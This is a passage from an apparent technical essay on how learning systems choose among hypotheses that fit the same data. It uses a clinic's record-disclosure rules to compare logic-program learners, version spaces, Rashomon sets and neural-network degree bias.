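For yes-or-no features, the counterpart of frequency is degree. With features and verdicts coded as +1 and −1, as in the clinic's linear model, every function of the features equals exactly one weighted sum of products of features, known as its Fourier expansion. The degree of a product is the number of features in it, and the degree of a function is that of the largest product in its expansion. With *c* for consent and *s* for staff, the clinic's four original hypotheses are:

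| Hypothesis | Fourier expansion | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | *c* | 1 |
| Staff | *s* | 1 |
| Consent and staff | ½(−1 + *c* + *s* + *cs*) | 2 |
| Consent or staff | ½(1 + *c* + *s* − *cs*) | 2 |

The coefficient of a product is the verdict multiplied by that product, averaged over all possible inputs. For the rule "consent and staff" and the product *cs*, the four values are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the coefficient is ½.

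Length and degree largely agree here, since both favour the two one-condition rules, but they disagree about the eleven conditions. The squared coefficients of any yes-or-no function add up to 1, so they show how much of the function lies at each degree. The even-number policy is a single product of all eleven features with its sign reversed, so it has degree 11 and no lower-degree terms. The threshold also has degree 11, but most of its expansion consists of single features.

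| Policy | Literals with recursion | Literals without | Share at degree 1 | Share at degree 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number | 9 | 12,288 | 0% | 100% |
| At least six | 29 | 3,234 | 67% | 6% |

High-degree functions are hard for neural networks to learn. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained a multilayer network on the parity of 30 features, and it failed even with 100,000 examples. The same network succeeded when they trained it first on inputs with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on.

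### The lowest-degree function that fits

Abbe and colleagues mainly study what a network does with combinations of features that never occur in training, after it has learned the right answer for all the others. One of their examples is a majority vote among three people, in which the first two never both vote no in the training data. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the majority is

½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃).

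Since *x*₁ or *x*₂ is always +1 in training, (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) is always zero. Adding any multiple of it leaves the fit unchanged, and adding ½*x*₃ times it cancels the product of three features:

½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃).

This function has degree 2 and fits the training data perfectly. But if the first two people vote no and the third votes yes, it outputs 1, so the motion passes with one vote for and two against.

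Abbe and colleagues predict that several kinds of network will learn such a function. They rank all the functions that fit by the sum of their squared coefficients at the highest degree, break ties at the next degree down, and so on, until exactly one function ranks lowest. For the clinic's log, that function is ½(*c* + *s*), the average of the consent rule and the staff rule. Its only nonzero coefficients are at degree 1, where their squares add up to ½, compared with 1 for either rule alone. The clinic's linear model learned the same function, which favors neither rule when they disagree, when training started from zero weights. A logic learner has to return a rule set, and no rule set can express this average.

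The main theorem concerns networks whose first layer stays fixed at random weights while gradient descent trains the outer layer from zero with squared error. The target function must depend on a small, fixed number of features, while the number of units and the total number of features *d* grow without limit. The squared coefficient of a product of *k* features in a typical random unit is of order *d*⁻ᵏ, so building that product from random units requires outer weights with a squared norm of order *d*ᵏ. With 15 features, a product of two requires a squared norm roughly 15 times as large as a single feature does, so the fit with the smallest outer weights uses single features wherever they suffice.

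The experiments extend the result to transformers, for which there is no proof. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on three functions of 15 features, ten times each, leaving certain combinations out of the training data. For all three, the averaged result was very close to the lowest-degree function. Multilayer networks showed this tendency more weakly and learned a mixture of the lowest-degree function and the true one.

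This tendency can cause large errors on parity. If the training inputs contain at most six −1s, some function of degree 6 or less fits them all. For the parity of 15 features, Abbe and colleagues' bound implies that this function has a squared test error above nine million, although every correct answer is 1 or −1. The recursive grammar gives the right answer for any number of 1s, so the bias towards short rules is far better here.

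### Exceptions to the lowest-degree tendency

The theorem requires activation functions that respond to products of every relevant degree, and ReLU only partly meets this requirement. In one test, a random-feature network with ReLU units gave equal weight to a product of three features and a product of four, although the product of three would have been enough.

The tendency can also weaken when nearly all the features matter. Abbe and colleagues' transformers almost learned the true parity of four features when the input had no other features, even though one of the four never changed in training. Adding a few irrelevant features restored the preference for the lower degree. The clinic has only two features and both may matter, so the theorem gives no firm prediction for it.

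Details of the architecture can also affect which function a network learns. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers without positional encodings, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, to learn the product of the first two of 16 features while one of those two stayed at +1. The product's coefficient in the learned function was 0.55 when the first feature was constant and about zero, as the lowest-degree tendency predicts, when the second was.

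Engineers can reverse the tendency when they know which inputs should interact. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the parity of two bits with one combination left out. Over five runs, the standard transformer scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the missing one. When they added a mask, a table of adjustable numbers that makes some positions draw more on others, and set it to link the two relevant bits, the transformer scored 100% on both the seen and missing combinations. When they put the same pattern into the starting weights instead, the score on the missing combination stayed at 0%, apparently because training erased the pattern.

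A mask also helped with three-digit multiplication. Models trained on 3% of the possible pairs reached 77.5% accuracy on the rest with a mask and 6.5% without one. But Ma and colleagues designed each mask from their knowledge of the task, so it works much like a metarule chosen because it suits the answer.

### Length depends on the vocabulary

Like the bias of a network, the length of a rule is not fixed; it depends on the available predicates. If the clinic's programmers add a predicate "authorised" to the background knowledge and define it as the conjunction of consent and staff, the most cautious policy becomes disclose(R) ← authorised(R). This rule has two literals, so it ties with the consent and staff rules. Under the old vocabulary, no positive weights on the literals could have produced this tie.

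A different form could make it the shortest of all. Suppose the clinic records each request as "authorised", "consent only" or "staff only". The consent rule must then cover both "authorised" and "consent only", which takes two rules.

| Hypothesis | Literals with "consented" and "staff" | After adding "authorised" | With the three headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Staff | 2 | 2 | 4 |
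| Consent and staff | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Consent or staff | 4 | 4 | 6 |

All three vocabularies describe the same twenty requests and can express the same four policies, but a learner that minimises rule length would reach different conclusions depending on which vocabulary it used.

In practice, people usually choose the vocabulary with the answer in mind. In *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming*, Patsantzis (2026) says that users tailor the background knowledge to each learning target and select negative examples by hand. Patsantzis's system, Poker, needs less help. In one case, it generated its own negative examples and learned to recognise strings of 1s followed by the same number of 0s from three labelled strings and some unlabelled ones, with a vocabulary of only 1, 0 and the empty string. But Patsantzis still had to work out by hand a set of rule templates general enough for every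 language of this type.

Another remedy is to let the learner invent predicates and count their definitions towards the total. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) describes how a learner can define even numbers from zero and the successor relation by inventing a predicate for "two more than". The whole program has eight literals, but it would need only five if the user had supplied that predicate. By the same count, a learner that invented "authorised" would need three literals to define it and two to use it, so the original three-literal rule would be shorter.

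### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The cost of definitions also limits how far two languages can disagree. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at what is now known as the invariance theorem. Let K_A(*x*) and K_B(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, the length of its shortest program, in languages A and B. If both languages can express every possible computation, there is a constant *C* such that

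|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *C* for every string *x*.

The proof uses a program in A that starts with an interpreter for B and then includes the shortest B program for *x*. The interpreter's length does not depend on *x*. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

If the complexities of two strings differ by more than 2*C* in either language, the same string must therefore be simpler in both. This is reassuring for long programs, but an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, and the clinic's hypotheses are strings of only four bits. The theorem therefore allows either the consent rule (0011) or "consent and staff" (0001) to be simpler.

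Most logic learners use languages too restricted for the theorem to apply, but the same reasoning holds. A rule set that uses "authorised" can include the definition instead, which adds three literals. That addition hardly matters when rival rule sets differ by hundreds of literals, but it decides the result for the clinic, where "consent and staff" is only one literal longer than the consent rule. Muhlstein's objection that simplicity depends on the language is therefore strongest for the small rule sets that logic learners usually produce.

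### Networks depend on how the inputs are coded

Adding "authorised" also changes the result for a network, and more decisively. Suppose the clinic's linear model gets "authorised" as a third input *a*, which is +1 if both consent and staff are +1 and −1 otherwise. All three inputs are always equal in the log, so training from zero gives each a weight of 1/3. For a request with consent but no staff requester, the output is 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3, and it is the same for a staff request without consent. The model now refuses both, so it has learned "consent and staff". A logic learner given the same predicate would have a three-way tie between "consent", "staff" and "authorised".

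Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, found a similar dependence in image networks. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups of five and added a fourth channel to the red, green and blue ones. The new channel held an artificial pattern that let one straight boundary separate the two groups perfectly. A network could therefore tell the groups apart using either the photographs or the much simpler pattern.

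A plain multilayer network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, used it only if it lay along a direction to which the untrained network was already sensitive. If it lay along one of the least sensitive directions, they ignored it and used the photographs, even though this gave lower test accuracy. Changing the direction only rotates the inputs, so a straight boundary separates the pattern just as easily. The data were artificial and each result averaged three runs, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that these architectures always prefer the geometrically simplest boundary.

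The coding of numbers matters in the same way. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) considers multiplication when at least one of the two numbers is 1 in every training example, so that both *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 fit the data. If the numbers can only be 1 or −1, the lowest-degree tendency favours the second function. With a wider range of integers, transformers sometimes learned a function of higher degree. For networks with a fixed random layer, Pushkin and colleagues proved that the tendency returns if the inputs are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane.

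### When a network supplies the predicates

Neurosymbolic systems combine the two approaches. In a common design, a network identifies concepts in an image, and logical rules written by a person turn them into an answer. People can inspect the rules, but the training examples often label only the final answer, so the meaning of the network's concepts is underdetermined.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a neuro-symbolic system follows its rules and predicts the right labels, but from wrongly identified concepts. Its example is a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that systematically mistakes each for the other still stops whenever it should. Training images with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not reveal the mistake, because swapping the two concepts doesn't change the rule's output.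 The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers later add a rule that distinguishes between them, such as one allowing ambulances to pass a red light when there is no pedestrian. An ambulance approaching a pedestrian at a green light would then detect a red light and no pedestrian, and drive on.

Other shortcuts depend on gaps in the data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a standard test in which a system sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If every training pair combines a 1 or a 3 with a 2 or a 4, the network can read each 1 as 2, each 2 as 1, each 3 as 4 and each 4 as 3, and still get every training sum right.

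| Images | Correct reading | Network's reading | Sum in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 + 4 | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 7 |

Under this reading, the system misidentifies every digit but still gets all the training sums right. Given a 1 and a 3, it would answer 6 instead of 4. Adding one training pair of two 1s would rule this reading out, because their sum must be 2.

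*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which exchanging concepts leaves all the constraints satisfied. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), standard gradient training cannot escape a shortcut because the loss is already as low as it can be. The remedy it describes is to label one image of each digit, which distinguishes the correct solution from the shortcut. Evans and Grefenstette avoided the problem in their image tests by connecting their rule learner to a network already trained on digits.

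### Is choosing a bias a value judgment?

Someone has to choose the vocabulary, the coding of the inputs and the measure of simplicity, because the examples do not determine them. Philosophers disagree about what kind of choice this is. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* examines an argument by Johnson (2024) that learning algorithms cannot be free of social values even in principle. Because data underdetermine conclusions, a learner needs some further principle, such as simplicity, and Johnson argues that the reasons for choosing one principle over another will include social and political ones. A principle that seems purely scientific can also have values built into it. Johnson's example is a sleeping drug whose trials took the male metabolism as the norm, which was simpler but led women to take doses that were too high.

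Sterkenburg finds the argument hasty, because a bias can express a factual belief. A chemist who thinks that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can generalise from a single sample of a salt, and the reason for doing so is a belief about crystals rather than a social value. If Hume was right that induction has no ultimate justification, factual reasons eventually run out, but social values would not provide that justification either.

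"No free lunch" theorems show that every learner does badly on some possible distributions. Dotan (2021) argues from them that accuracy alone cannot select a hypothesis, and proposes values as natural candidates to help guide the choice. Sterkenburg replies that beliefs about the subject matter can also guide it.

Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that value judgments are unavoidable in practice, and gives the example of an early network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers chose a convolutional architecture partly because a digit stays the same when it moves slightly. They chose squared error partly for convenience, since gradient descent cannot work with a plain count of mistakes. Sterkenburg also mentions the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis is objective once a language is fixed, but that the choice of language is pragmatic.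 The predicate "authorised" raises the same issue.

Sterkenburg's distinction applies to the clinic. If the clinic already has a policy on staff requests without consent, a bias towards the consent rule is a guess about that policy. If nobody has decided the matter, the bias has no policy to match, and choosing it amounts to making one.

Even where a policy exists, wrongly releasing a record is worse than wrongly refusing to, because a patient can ask again but the clinic cannot take back a record that someone has read. Philosophers call this inductive risk, meaning that how much evidence a conclusion needs depends on the harm done if it is wrong. Sterkenburg sets the argument aside but notes that it is generally considered the strongest one for the role of values. The argument would give the clinic a reason to prefer "consent and staff", even though that rule is longer than the consent rule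 in the original vocabulary and has a higher degree.

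## Finding the points where rival rules disagree

The clinic can weigh a wrong disclosure against a wrong refusal only if someone notices which requests its candidate rules treat differently. When the candidates are written rules, a solver can list the ones that fit the log and then construct a request on which two of them give opposite answers.

### Keeping every rule that fits

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed that a learner keep all the rules consistent with the examples so far, instead of choosing one. This set is the version space. Each new example removes the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell called the procedure candidate elimination and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

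A version space can be too large to write out, but its members are ordered by generality. One rule is more general than another if it covers every case the other covers and some more. A member is on the specific boundary if no other member is more specific, and on the general boundary if no other member is more general. All other members lie between the two boundaries, so the boundaries describe the whole set.

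A textbook example from Mitchell (1997) concerns four days on which someone did or did not enjoy a water sport. The three enjoyable days were sunny and warm with a strong wind, and the other was rainy and cold with a strong wind. Their remaining features varied. If a rule must be a list of required conditions, six rules fit:

- The specific boundary is the rule that requires sun, warmth and strong wind.
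- The general boundary has two rules, one that requires only sun and one that requires only warmth.
- Three rules lie between them, each requiring two of the three conditions.

The boundaries also show whether the examples determine how to classify a new day. All six rules accept a day if every rule on the specific boundary accepts it, and all six reject it if every rule on the general boundary rejects it. The rules disagree about a cold, sunny day, so a learner that reports only what the evidence establishes would decline to classify it.

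For the clinic, "consent and staff" is the specific boundary and "consent or staff" is the general one. If the language allowed only one rule, the general boundary would consist of the consent rule and the staff rule. If the clinic then decided to disclose in both missing cases, no rule would be left. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* notes that candidate elimination has no bias beyond its language and that the version space can easily become empty. An empty version space shows that the language is too narrow or that a label is wrong, but not which.

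### Listing the rules that tie

A solver can also list every rule set that minimizes its objective. After finding one, it adds a constraint that forbids that rule set and searches again at the same objective value, until none remains. Raising the limit on the objective then gives every rule set within a chosen margin of the best. The table shows the results for the clinic when the objective is the number of literals and every rule set must fit the log.

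| Most literals allowed | Rule sets found | Different policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |

The last three rule sets add a redundant rule to a policy already on the list. In larger problems, such duplicates can far outnumber the distinct policies. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026) describe a small task with eight predicates and at most four literals per rule, which allows at least 3,183,545 rules, and so 2 to the power 3,183,545 rule sets. Before learning starts, their program, Shrinker, removes redundant rules, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and an integer. Ten seconds of this sometimes cut learning time from more than ten hours to two seconds, and they prove that it never removes an optimal hypothesis.

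That guarantee doesn't extend to near-optimal hypotheses. Shrinker determines redundancy from the facts in the background knowledge, and in the clinic's facts, every request with consent came from staff. Shrinker could therefore infer that consent implies staff, just as it infers that odd numbers are integers, and remove the rule that requires both, which is the clinic's most cautious policy. The clinic could prevent this by adding two invented requests to the background knowledge, one with consent only and one from staff only.

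### From a list to a question

A separating case for two rule sets is an input that satisfies one but not the other. For the consent rule and the staff rule, the solver looks for values that make exactly one of "consented" and "staff" true. Constraints in the background knowledge can exclude combinations that cannot occur.

With more than two candidate rules, the most useful case is one that divides them evenly. Suppose the solver proposes a case in which a patient has signed a form asking the clinic to send the record to an outside specialist. The consent rule and "consent or staff" allow the disclosure, while the other two forbid it. Whichever answer the clinic gives, two rules remain, and a case about an employee who lacks the patient's consent shows which one is correct.

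| Consenting patient, requester not staff | Staff requester, no consent | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
| disclose | disclose | Consent or staff |
| disclose | refuse | Consent |
| refuse | disclose | Staff |
| refuse | refuse | Consent and staff |

Two rulings are thus enough to decide among the rules that the twenty logged requests left possible. No method could guarantee this with one ruling, because a yes-or-no answer can only split the rules into two groups.

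The language bias determines how much each answer reveals. In the example of the form with eleven conditions, suppose that every granted request met all eleven and every refused one met none. If the policy must be a single list of required conditions, 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 policies fit, and eleven questions are enough to find the right one. Each question describes a request that meets every condition except one, and the answer shows whether the policy requires that condition. If the policy could be any function of the eleven conditions, an answer about one input would reveal nothing about the others, and someone would have to rule on all 2,046 missing inputs.

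People can also judge a concrete case without reading logic. Leech and colleagues cite a study in which 16 participants could not infer a concept themselves but could apply it after seeing a learned program for it. More complex programs were harder to apply. A privacy officer with no opinion about whether a rule should use "and" or "or" may still know whether the specialist should get the record. The officer's decision then becomes a new labelled example that colleagues can dispute and any later learner can use.

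The officer may also rely on a fact the predicates don't cover. If the answer about the employee is "yes, in an emergency", the clinic needs a predicate for emergencies. If the officer only said "yes", the clinic would be left with the staff rule or "consent or staff", and both would let employees read records when there is no emergency.

In science, an experiment can supply the answer. The Robot Scientist, which Cropper and Dumančić describe, used ILP to form hypotheses about yeast genes, devised experiments to test them, physically ran the experiments and repeated the cycle. Some experiments remove many more hypotheses than others. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) listed every Boolean hypothesis that fitted published data on whether yeast survives without certain genes. The list shrank as they added results for pairs of missing genes. The result for one pair, whose joint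 removal is lethal, shortened it far more than the others.

### When the comparison becomes hard or impossible

With *k* yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ inputs, so comparing two rule sets is a finite check, but thirty features already give more than a billion inputs. Solvers avoid trying them one by one, but no known method is fast in every case. Cropper and colleagues cite a proof that even determining whether a single rule is free of redundant literals is coNP-complete, which means no efficient general algorithm is known. Leech and colleagues note that checking a learned program against a written specification is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, but often easy in practice for logic programs.

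When rules are recursive, there may be no general way to check whether two rule sets ever disagree. Prolog, a common language for logic programs, can express any computation. So for any computer program, we can write one rule set that accepts a number *n* if the program stops within *n* steps, and another that accepts nothing. The two disagree somewhere exactly when the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program. Datalog is a restricted form of Prolog in which a learner can always determine whether a rule covers a given case. But no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recursive Datalog programs, whether they agree on every possible set of facts.

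A solver can still search through inputs in order of size. If two programs always give an answer and disagree somewhere, the search will eventually find an input where they differ. Until it does, it can't rule out a disagreement on some larger input. For example, one program might be the recursive grammar for an even number of 1s, while the other lists the right answer for every binary string of up to twenty digits and rejects longer ones. They agree on the first 2,097,151 strings but disagree on a string of twenty-one zeros.

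The list also includes only rules that the language bias can express. If the clinic's real policy depends on urgency and the background knowledge has no predicate for it, two rulings will still narrow the list to a single, wrong rule.

### Letting several optimal rules vote

Most ILP systems return one hypothesis and don't show its rivals. In *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, Liu and Cropper (2025) tested whether keeping more than one hypothesis improves predictions. They ran Popper for up to an hour per task and saved each hypothesis that was at least as good as the best so far. They then predicted new cases by a vote among the saved hypotheses, giving more weight to those that were accurate and had a short description length.

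Liu and Cropper ran 37 learning problems with three cost functions each and counted these as 111 tasks. Voting improved accuracy on 45 tasks and reduced it on three. Mean accuracy rose by 11.8% with a cost function that prioritizes reducing false negatives and tends to overfit, but by only 0.2% with ErrorSize and 0.5% with MDL.

They also measured the effect of keeping several optimal hypotheses instead of one. This improved accuracy on 7 of the 111 tasks and left the rest unchanged, for a mean gain of 0.03%. Five of the seven were Alzheimer's drug tasks with the MDL cost function.

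Liu and Cropper's experiment shows that keeping several optimal rules adds little accuracy on familiar data. It does not show that the rules hardly differ, because it does not measure how far they diverge under a distribution shift. Each dataset was split into training, validation and test examples in the ratio 7:2:1, so the test examples came from the same source as the rest. Similarly, keeping both the consent rule and the staff rule would not improve accuracy on held-out requests from the clinic's log, because the two rules always agree there.

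Voting can also hide a disagreement that a person ought to see. If the consent rule and the staff rule are the only saved hypotheses, each gets half the weight, and the method outputs yes when the yes votes reach half. The clinic would therefore disclose records in both missing cases. This policy is "consent or staff", the most permissive of the four, and it differs from both saved rules.

### Near-optimal trees and rule sets

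Researchers have gone further in listing rivals for decision trees. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the existence of many different models that do about equally well. A Rashomon set contains every model whose cost is within a stated margin of the best. For trees, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, define the cost as

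γ × (number of leaves) + (number of mistakes),

where a leaf is an end point at which the tree gives its verdict and γ is the penalty for each one. The set then contains every tree, up to a chosen depth, whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. Unlike a strict version space, it tolerates some mistakes, so one wrong label need not empty it.

With 20 features and a depth of four, the search space contains about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees. TreeFARMS (2022) and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) both list the whole Rashomon set exactly, and SORTeD can also stop early with a partial list. In the worst case, both need exponential time for each tree they return.

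PRAXIS, a method by Heile and colleagues, speeds up the search by approximating it. For each possible test, it quickly completes the tree with a heuristic and discards the test if the completed tree scores too poorly. It can miss a good tree if the heuristic completes it badly, but in the experiments it regularly recovered almost the whole set, using far less time and memory. Its running time per tree grows only polynomially with the number of features and the depth.

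A list can also be incomplete because PRAXIS skips any test that would leave one branch without training examples. All the clinic's requests in the "yes" branch of a consent test are from staff, so PRAXIS would never test for staff there. It would return the consent tree and the staff tree but never "consent and staff" or "consent or staff", however wide the margin. Skipping such tests is reasonable for someone interested in training accuracy, because the tests cannot change it, but it removes trees that differ only on combinations missing from the data.

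Most methods first turn numbers such as age into yes-or-no features, which limits where a tree can split them. *ArborEnum* (2026) lists near-optimal trees without this step, and its experiments show that a coarse conversion can miss many trees and important features. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) lists near-optimal sets of rules by starting from candidate rules and finding every selection whose objective value is below a limit. Each candidate must cover enough training examples, so a rule about a combination that never occurs in the data would not be included.

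Two methods use these lists to choose questions. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) treats the near-optimal trees as a committee and asks for labels where its members disagree. It warns that strongly correlated trees can make the committee seem to agree more than it does. *REALITrees* (2026) describes the Rashomon set as an approximate version space and recomputes it after every new label. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites earlier work in which such committees learned faster and predicted better. However, a committee that can choose only from requests the clinic has already received may never find one that separates the consent tree from the staff tree, while a solver can construct one.

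### Near-optimal rules on changed data

No published study appears to list the optimal hypotheses of an ILP system and then compare them on data from a different source. The nearest evidence is from decision trees. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered inputs so that the best tree got them wrong, then tested the other near-optimal trees on them. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's on the original data tended to do better. Similarly good trees can therefore fail on different inputs, although these inputs were altered to fool one tree and don't represent a natural shift in the data.

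Their measure of difference would miss the clinic's problem because it counts disagreements on the original data, where the consent tree and the staff tree always agree.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that near-optimal models stay near-optimal when the inputs shift slightly. The theorem assumes that the labels depend on the inputs in the same way as before, and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new inputs (a measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most ε²/8. Any model within ε/2 of the best on the old data is then within ε of the best on the new data. The theorem covers only very small shifts. With ε at two percentage points, the limit on the divergence is 0.00005. If the clinic's requests stay the same apart from a few with a new combination of features, the theorem applies only when those make up at most about one request in 20,000. It also bounds only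 average performance, so two models can both meet the bound and disagree about every new case.

Another experiment shows a clear divergence, this time between policies that choose a sequence of actions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compares five policies that behaved identically when they had five jobs to complete. With six to ten jobs, they behaved differently and had different success rates. A combined policy that allowed any action chosen by at least one of the five still contained a way to succeed every time, which could have been lost by keeping only one policy.

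Publishing a list of rival rules can expose confidential training data. Hsu and colleagues found that an attacker could reconstruct training records more accurately from many near-optimal trees than from a few, especially if the trees were diverse. A clinic might therefore let its own staff examine the alternatives but release only the rule it adopts.

### Language models as a source of rival rules

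A language model can propose rules without a formal search, but it may not find all the rules that fit. *HypoSpace* tests this on problems whose valid answers are all known. In the version closest to the clinic's problem, the model sees the outputs for some combinations of two yes-or-no inputs and must propose Boolean expressions that fit them. Chen and colleagues made the task harder by allowing more operators and longer expressions. The table gives the average share of the valid expressions that each model found.

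| Model | Basic | Extended | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 72% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70% | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 27% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 15% | 11% |

More attempts did not reliably help. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals three models could make on the hardest level, one found slightly more of the list and two found less. The models also tended to propose simple expressions. In one comparison, none of the seven models tested found a valid expression with more than three operators until the prompts specified how many operators to use. The best model then found only 17% of those expressions, and the change lowered GPT-5's overall score.

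The low scores exaggerate how many real alternatives the models missed. There are only 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, but the benchmark can count expressions as different even if they always give the same output. For example, "*x*" and "*x* and (*x* or *y*)" are equivalent, and a clinic would have no reason to want both. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. A separate test on causal graphs gives better evidence of incomplete coverage, because different answers represent different structures. When there were 160 valid graphs to find, GPT-5 proposed only valid graphs but found just 71% of the 160.

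*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) requires a model only to recognise whether the evidence settles an answer, not to produce a full list. Each problem describes an invented language with 128 possible versions, and three dictionary entries reduce these to 16. In one example, "helu" means "fox" in all 16, but eight put the subject first and eight put the verb first. The model should therefore translate "helu" and decline to answer the question about word order.

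Models with up to 32 billion parameters failed when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In all eight tests, their answer rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between questions the evidence settled and questions it did not. One model answered every question, and a larger one declined almost every one. With written reasoning, Qwen3-235B answered 43 percentage points more often when the evidence was sufficient than when it was not. It still solved all eight questions in only 11 of 192 groups of related questions, compared with none without written reasoning.

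A conventional program that read the same prompts and checked every possible language answered all 12,288 questions correctly. For small rule languages, this result supports having a language model suggest predicates or candidate rules and a solver find the remaining rivals and the cases where the rules disagree.

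## Finding the points where rival networks disagree

A solver can list the rules that fit a log, but engineers can only train a sample of the networks that fit and look for inputs on which those networks disagree. How much disagreement they find depends on how varied the sample is.

### Copies that differ only in their seed

The simplest sample is an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different seeds. For two networks *h* and *h*′ and a set of *n* inputs, the disagreement rate is

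Dis(*h*, *h*′) = (number of inputs for which *h*(*x*) ≠ *h*′(*x*)) / *n*.

The formula doesn't use labels, so engineers can compute the disagreement rate as soon as new data arrive. On the clinic's own requests, a copy that follows the consent rule and one that follows the staff rule never disagree. On the insurer's requests, which all have consent but come from outside the staff, the two copies disagree on every one, so the clinic would know to check before using either.

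If each input has one right answer, at least one network is wrong whenever two disagree, so their error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. Agreement doesn't show that either network is right, because both can make the same mistake. If each of the clinic's linear models is equally likely to learn either rule, two models will learn the same rule half the time. The chance that all the models learn the same rule falls to about 6% with five models and 0.2% with ten.

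Extra copies are much less useful when training favours one rule every time. Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the digit instead of the vehicle, so an ensemble of them would share the same mistakes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, every training photograph showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. An ensemble of two networks was only 34.8% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Using labelled photographs to pick the better network raised this to just 36.0%, because neither network was good.

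Each copy also requires another training run. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a method that needs only one run. It saves versions of the network during training and takes a weighted sum of the disagreements between their answers and the final one. Users then accept only the predictions with a low total. But the versions share a seed, so they are probably even more likely than separately trained copies to share a shortcut. Outsiders cannot compare seeds for most language models, because developers release a model from only one seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) names the Pythia and OLMo 2 models as options for studying such questions.

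### Training networks to use different features

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues train several networks together and penalise them for relying on the same features. To measure this, they use the input gradient ∇ₓ*f*(*x*), which lists how much a network's output changes with each part of the input. Two networks are independent at *x* if small random changes to *x* affect their outputs independently. For very small changes, the correlation between the two outputs is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The penalty is therefore

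cos²(∇ₓ*f*₁(*x*), ∇ₓ*f*₂(*x*)),

which is 0 for perpendicular gradients and 1 for parallel ones. Training minimises it for every pair of networks at every training input, along with the usual prediction error.

The input gradient of the clinic's linear model is its two weights. Two copies, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, have a penalty of 0.52, while the pure consent and staff rules have a penalty of zero. If two linear models fit the log and have perpendicular gradients, one must follow the consent rule and the other the staff rule. A third model could not be perpendicular to both, because there are only two inputs.

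Photographs have thousands of pixel values, so networks can satisfy the constraint in too many ways. Suppose the clinic's form has a third field that is always 0 because nobody fills it in. Two models with weights (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) have perpendicular weights, but both follow the consent rule on every real request. Image networks can likewise differ only in how they respond to pixel patterns that never occur in real photographs.

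Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel grids, called the data manifold. The researchers approximate it from unlabelled images, either with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, or with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct them. They then penalise the squared distance between each input gradient and its projection onto the manifold:

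‖proj(∇ₓ*f*(*x*)) − ∇ₓ*f*(*x*)‖².

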